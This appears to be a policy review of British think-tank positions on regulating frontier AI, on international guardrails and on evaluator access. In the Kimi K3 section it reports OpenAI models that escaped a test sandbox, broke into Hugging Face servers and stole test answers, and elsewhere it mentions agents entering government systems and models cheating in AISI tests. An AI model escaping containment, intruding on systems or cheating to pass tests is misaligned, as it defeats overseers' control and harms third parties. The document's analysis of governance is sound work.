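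Critics of the institute think its income affects its advice. In September 2025 Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, said Larry Ellison had given or pledged the institute more than £250 million since 2021, and quoted former employees who thought it had grown too close to Oracle, Ellison's company. Critics also object to its work for governments. The institute publishes research telling leaders to adopt AI quickly and also advises them on how to do it, so it has an interest in their taking the advice. The institute replies that donors do not decide its policies.

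The published papers offer evidence both for and against the idea that Oracle influences them. Advice to rely on foreign suppliers suits American cloud companies, including Oracle. But the January paper also warns against "sovereignty as a service", in which technology firms sell local versions of their clouds that look independent but deepen a country's dependence. Oracle sells such products. The paper also recommends systems that work with one another, so that no supplier can lock a government in. It is hard to believe that Oracle dictated those passages. Money could still influence which subjects the institute chooses and how optimistic it is about them, and outsiders would struggle to detect that.

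Contributors to the 2024 paper included people from Anthropic, Microsoft, Meta and Scale AI, companies that a frontier AI bill would regulate, as well as from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience and GovAI. According to an editor's note, contributing did not mean endorsing every point. Consulting companies about a law that will affect them is normal, and the paper still proposes binding duties. But the companies would probably also have chosen the main limit on that proposal, which is that AISI should not be a regulator.

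Shearer and Davies, writing in the journal Renewal, question the quality of the Tony Blair Institute's research. They recall the ridicule of its estimate that AI could save £40 billion across the public sector. Much of the ridicule was about the researchers' use of GPT-4 to assess which tasks AI could do. The estimate may not be wrong, but GPT-4's assessment of what language models can do is weak evidence for spending public money.

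### Policy Exchange and Onward

Policy Exchange's main contribution is about how government should organise itself. Ed de Minckwitz, a former Downing Street special adviser, argued in *Government in the Age of Superintelligence* (2025) that Britain's political, bureaucratic and regulatory structures could not cope with the speed and scale of the coming change, and warned that without reform the country could fall behind economically and geopolitically. (Superintelligence is AI that far surpasses people at nearly every intellectual task.) William Hague, Blair's co-author in 2023, wrote the foreword.

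City AM's *Government urged to add AI minister to every department* describes the two main proposals: a minister responsible for AI in every department, and an Office for Superintelligence that would give public bodies expert guidance and audit how well prepared the government was. The new office would be modelled on the Office for Budget Responsibility, the independent body that checks the government's economic and fiscal plans.

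Such an office would have a different job from AISI's. If AISI found that a new model could help someone attack hospital computers, the office could report that the health department had no plan for this. It would not need to regulate AI companies, and its influence would come from publishing unwelcome findings about ministers. The Office for Budget Responsibility can do this partly because the law gives it access to government information, and an Office for Superintelligence would presumably need the same access. The idea fits well with the Centre for Long-Term Resilience's call for officials to rehearse emergencies, although de Minckwitz seems more concerned with gaining the technology's benefits.

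Burnham's government has so far taken a more centralised approach, with an AI minister in the Cabinet Office and a Cabinet committee that the prime minister will chair. Policy Exchange's views on that arrangement, catastrophic risk, statutory powers for AISI and an AI bill are unconfirmed. Its latest confirmed work on the subject is the June 2025 report, which predates much of the current debate.

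Onward's latest relevant publication, the author of that publication and Onward's view of regulation are all unconfirmed. Its view cannot be inferred from its closeness to the Conservative Party, since a Conservative government founded AISI.

### The case for waiting

The Tony Blair Institute argued in 2024 that legislating early on AI could make Britain less attractive to investors, and that a law could soon be out of date. Recent American history supports the second point. The institute's paper discussed two ways of deciding which models a law should cover. President Biden's executive order used the amount of computing that went into training a model, and a Californian bill, SB 1047, used a training cost of $100 million. California's governor vetoed the bill within weeks, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. If Britain had aligned itself with either, it would have been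 following an abandoned policy.

But those measures fell for political reasons, and the 2024 paper had already suggested how to keep a British law from becoming outdated. Parliament could write the basic duties into an Act and let experts revise the technical details. A duty to report serious incidents, for example, would make sense however the next generation of models turned out. The worry about outdated law therefore supports careful drafting much more than it supports having no law.

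The effect on investment depends on what the law does. In 2024 Meta withheld some of its models from the European Union and blamed unpredictable regulation, though the dispute was largely about data protection. Losing access in this way is a real drawback for an institute that puts access to the best models first. A legal right for AISI to test models would deter companies less, because the leading ones already let it do so. A power to halt a release is more likely to put companies off, since they would have to plan for ministers using it.

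The Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee gave the strongest reply in November 2026. It agreed that Britain needs AI to spread throughout the economy, but argued that this will not happen unless people trust the technology, which would make safety rules part of a growth policy. AI agents had already damaged that trust by breaking out of test environments and getting into government systems.

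The Tony Blair Institute accepts much of this. In a July article, it blames decades of stagnation in nuclear power on the public and political reaction to Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, and fears that AI could go the same way. The comparison arguably supports the committee's case more than the institute's, because the backlash followed accidents, and better safety beforehand might have prevented both. The institute would answer that assurance can provide that safety without a broad new law. Yet it noted in a 2024 paper that companies in other industries often ignore voluntary codes when nobody monitors or enforces them.

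The committee's argument is also incomplete, because people use plenty of technology they distrust, especially when an employer requires it. Low trust may therefore slow adoption less than the committee expects. A law would also have to work well enough for the public to notice. The Ada Lovelace Institute's survey suggests that laws would make most people more comfortable with AI, but not that they would use it more.

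Advocates of delay also need to explain how long it should last. Mökander and the co-authors told ministers not to rush, but thought early 2025 might be the ideal time to introduce the bill. Nearly two years later there is still no bill, and the government now gives other reasons for waiting. Breese reports that Narayan told an event at Labour's 2026 conference that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, because it lacked the energy and data centres to build it and copyright law made training a frontier model illegal. Narayan also reportedly said he was not going to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". Limits on building models in Britain are a poor reason for having no law on frontier AI, since British hospitals and banks can use models trained abroad.

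Foreign developers do pose a difficulty because, as the 2024 paper pointed out, restricting a model only in Britain would do little for safety when most development happens elsewhere. The government may be looking for a way round this. According to Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, it tabled a clause for the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill in October that would let it inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. This would give the government a statutory power of access without an AI bill. The Prime Minister's Office did not mention the clause when it described its plans for the bill on 30 November, and it is unclear whether ministers still intend to pass it.

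## How do Chatham House and RUSI treat AI as a matter of foreign policy and security?

A British power to inspect AI companies abroad would be of little use if Washington ordered those companies to deny foreigners access. On 12 June 2026 the US commerce secretary told Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using its new models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. To ensure it complied, Anthropic cut off every customer, as Louise Marie Hurel recounts in RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*. The restrictions were temporary, but they showed how quickly an ally could lose access.

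A domestic regulator wants to know whether an AI product is safe enough to use in Britain. Foreign-policy researchers at Chatham House and RUSI are more likely to ask whether Britain could still get the product after a quarrel with the White House, which allies are equally exposed, and what Britain could offer in return. Defence researchers also have to think about attack and deterrence, because fines don't deter foreign intelligence services. According to Anthropic, a Chinese state-sponsored group used a commercially available model in late 2025 to automate most of an operation against about thirty targets. A British AI bill could have put duties on the model's developer, but it would not have deterred the attackers.

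### Chatham House's advice to Burnham

A week before Burnham took office, Chatham House's *What the UK government should do on AI and tech policy* (2026) advised the next prime minister to rely less on closeness to Washington. It is an "expert comment", so the views are its author's. The author thought the old approach was already failing. A technology deal with the United States, supposedly worth £150 billion in investment, was reportedly on ice, and the US Embassy had objected to Britain's ban on social media for under-16s. The comment sets three priorities:

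- **Build leverage.** The government should find and clear the shortages of energy, grid connections, factories and laboratories that would stop Britain from making use of cheap AI. It should also find safe ways to use NHS data. It should not try to out-build the US or China in computing power, but should have enough at home to run critical AI services.
- **Lead at home.** Britain should make good use of digital identity and of AI in public services. It should also build on AISI's work, which gives it "international standing that capital cannot buy".
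- **Pool capacity.** Allies should agree common standards, for example for NATO's cloud computing, so that they can buy together and avoid dependence on one supplier. Britain should also fund open-source projects with European and Commonwealth partners.

Like the Tony Blair Institute, the author accepts that the best models will keep coming from America. But the advice under "build leverage" is mostly about prosperity. Better grid connections would help British firms but would give the US no reason to keep supplying them with models. NHS data and AISI are better sources of leverage, because other countries might want what they offer. The author does not call for an AI bill or statutory powers.

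Eleven days later, Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) turned to safety. During an internal test, OpenAI models had reportedly found a previously unknown software flaw, escaped their sealed environment and reached the internet. They then broke into the servers of Hugging Face, another AI company, and stole the answers to the test. The arguments in Washington that week were about Kimi K3, a Chinese model that could compete with the leading American ones. Its developer had promised to publish its weights.

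The comment argues that both governments were disputing who should have which models, when what the models could do mattered more. The models that escaped ran on American chips in an American data centre, so banning Chinese models would not have helped. If Washington does restrict Chinese models, the author wants Britain not to follow, because a ban would hurt firms that cannot afford American prices. The venture capital firm A16Z estimates that about 80% of start-ups using open models depend on Chinese ones. The economic argument is reasonable, but it does not answer the Commons business committee's worry that nobody can control such models after their release.

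The comment's alternative is technical credibility like AISI's. In the same week, AISI published research in which every model it tested sometimes cheated to achieve an objective. But the Hugging Face incident fits this argument poorly, because it happened inside a company's private research environment before any outside audit was due. To catch something similar, AISI would need access while a company was still developing a model, and the comment doesn't propose a way to get it.

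### Can Britain use the G20 to agree guardrails?

Alex Krasodomski has been writing about international agreement on AI all year, and in March he was rather pessimistic about it. In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) concluded that rapid progress might become politically possible only in a crisis, when the consequences of doing nothing were too serious to ignore. They therefore recommended preparing for one, with back-channels between governments and ways for companies and governments to share information. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience wants similar preparation within Britain.

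In September, Krasodomski (2026) urged readers of *Is AI really getting out of control?* to take a warning from Anthropic seriously, but said it should not become a cover for entrenching American laboratories or escalating the rivalry with Beijing. By December he was arguing that Britain could use its G20 presidency to lead on global guardrails against loss of control, provided it had the support of the United States and China. That is more hopeful than the March paper, unless the autumn's cyber-attacks and the AISI directors' warning count as the crisis.

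Both countries have to take part because an agreement among the other members would bind hardly anyone who trains a frontier model. If only one joined, its companies would complain that they were giving the lead to the other country's companies. Krasodomski's September warning suggests another reason. If American laboratories had too much say in the guardrails, Beijing could dismiss the guardrails as a way to protect those laboratories from competition.

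The United States is the most obvious obstacle. In September Burnham offered Britain to the UN General Assembly as an "honest broker" on AI standards. Hours earlier, according to Hits Radio's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments*, Trump had told the same meeting that he would resist attempts to rein in "super intelligence". China looks easier to work with, since Xi Jinping called in July for AI to remain under human control. But Xi was also promoting a new World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which China wants as a counterweight to American influence over AI rules, and China may prefer to negotiate there.

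Military competition makes this harder still. *How a surge in defence and dual-use technology investment* (Bego, 2026), also from Chatham House, describes a boom in defence technology, a blurring line between civilian and military work, and a pursuit of sovereign AI. A government whose armed forces rely on a model is unlikely to let foreign inspectors examine it.

The G20 works by consensus and cannot enforce what it agrees, so Burnham might get every signature by making the text vague. That would also be a failure, though harder to recognise. One test of the final wording is whether it would have required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face break-in, to whom and how quickly.

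If the two big powers refuse, Britain could still work with others. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (October 2026) argues that other middle powers increasingly see the need to co-operate and that Britain should help. Such a group could agree on how to test models and what to demand from companies that sell to its governments, but it would have much less control over how those companies train their models.

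### RUSI on access and security

RUSI has research groups on terrorism, organised crime and warfare, but its 2026 work on how outsiders get access to frontier models bears most directly on AISI. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, drew on 39 experts and three online workshops held between October and December 2025. They wanted to know how independent evaluators could examine a model without making it easier to steal or misuse. Evaluators who see more of a model can test it better, but anyone who hacks or bribes them also gets more. The report describes three levels of access:

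| Level | What evaluators get | What it is good for |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Black-box | They can send prompts and read the answers, with basic documentation | Basic checks and finding some vulnerabilities |
| Grey-box | They also see some internal data and can retrain the model on examples of their own | Drawing out abilities that ordinary prompts might miss |
| White-box | They have full access to the weights, training data and the developer's own findings | Probably the most accurate assessment of risk |

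Hurel and colleagues identify seven security risks, including theft of the model and access that continues after a test ends. They rate how serious each risk is for six types of access, then suggest precautions and say whether the developer, the evaluator or both should take them. But their first recommendation is that security concerns should not get in the way of safety-critical testing.

The ratings are informed opinion, because they came from the workshops rather than a count of actual breaches. Participants included people from frontier laboratories, and Google, which has an interest in the terms of access, supported the project. The study also leaves out open models and testing by government regulators, so it cannot settle whether AISI should have statutory powers, but it would still help anyone drafting them. The European Union's code of practice calls for "appropriate access" without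 defining it, and if a British Act did the same, a company could offer black-box access and say it had complied.

Hurel's June commentary is more political. She is a senior research fellow in RUSI's Cyber and Tech group and worries about "securitisation", which happens when governments treat an issue as such an urgent threat that a few people can make decisions outside normal politics. She sees signs of it in AISI's change of name from "Safety" to "Security" and in an executive order that Trump issued ten days before the Anthropic directive. The order provides for the US government to see certain models before any other "trusted partner", and the threshold for selecting those models is classified. Companies take part voluntarily, but Hurel points out that Washington can also compel them to.

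She complains that nobody outside can see or challenge the criteria governments use to test models, and that a company negotiating alone is poorly placed to resist pressure, though she does not object to the testing itself. Countries that fear being cut off may turn to Chinese open models instead. She also thinks attention to frontier AI may distract from basic cyber-security, such as protection against phishing. These are good criticisms of the American order, but AISI's new name is weak evidence of its priorities. AISI has continued to publish research on how models misbehave, and its directors' letter to Burnham was about loss of control.

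Hurel proposes shared, published standards on who gets access to a model, when and for what purpose. She contrasts the secrecy of the American order with the EU's AI Office, which can demand information and evaluate models under a published law. But she notes that laboratories are reluctant to give that office access because it is a regulator, which is what Mökander feared would happen to AISI. She does not ask for a British law or new powers for AISI.

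Other writers on RUSI's website take quite different positions. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, a commentary on the 2025 summit, observed that governments seemed to no longer want significant regulation. In *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*, a former defence secretary calls for a ban and presents it as a condition of British AI sovereignty. Because this is a guest article, it is not evidence that RUSI wants a ban.

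### Does testing expertise give Britain influence?

Both July comments from Chatham House assume that AISI's expertise gives Britain influence abroad. The best evidence for this comes from outside the eight think tanks, in Cavanaugh and Singer's *Burnham Has a Narrow Window to Shape UK AI Policy* (2026). They report that AISI was the only non-American body to get early access to Anthropic's Mythos models, so that it could look for vulnerabilities before the models reached critical infrastructure. They also credit AISI with bringing together more than 100 experts to write the International AI Safety Report. Cavanaugh is not completely detached, since he was a fellow at GovAI, which AISI's vice-chair helped to found, but early access to Mythos is a concrete achievement.

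The spread of AI safety institutes to other countries is further evidence of some British influence, although it also gives Britain more competitors. Opinio Juris' *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025) calls this kind of institute a major British contribution to AI governance. According to CEPA, an American think tank, Germany, Brazil, Israel and China have set up institutes since an international network of them began in 2024.

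Companies have their own reasons to co-operate with AISI. It had assessed 30 models by the end of 2025, and as part of a government it can draw on national security information that private evaluators don't have. But the US government can offer Anthropic or OpenAI the same sort of help, along with large contracts. If AISI threatened to stop testing a company's models, the company would risk losing some useful advice and a little credibility, which is much less serious than losing a market.

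The events of June show how fragile this arrangement is. Read literally, the order to Anthropic covered AISI's British staff, though it is unconfirmed whether they lost access. The executive order gives the US government priority over AISI. A statutory right to test models would help if a company withdrew its co-operation for commercial reasons, but probably not against an order from Washington, because an American company facing contradictory orders would likely obey the government that can shut down its headquarters.

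AISI's expertise has given Britain early knowledge of upcoming AI systems and a voice when governments discuss how to test them, but there is little sign yet that it can change what Washington or the laboratories decide. The international standards that AISI is due to propose before the G20 meets in Miami may be a better test of its influence than Mythos was, because other governments can adopt them without American permission.
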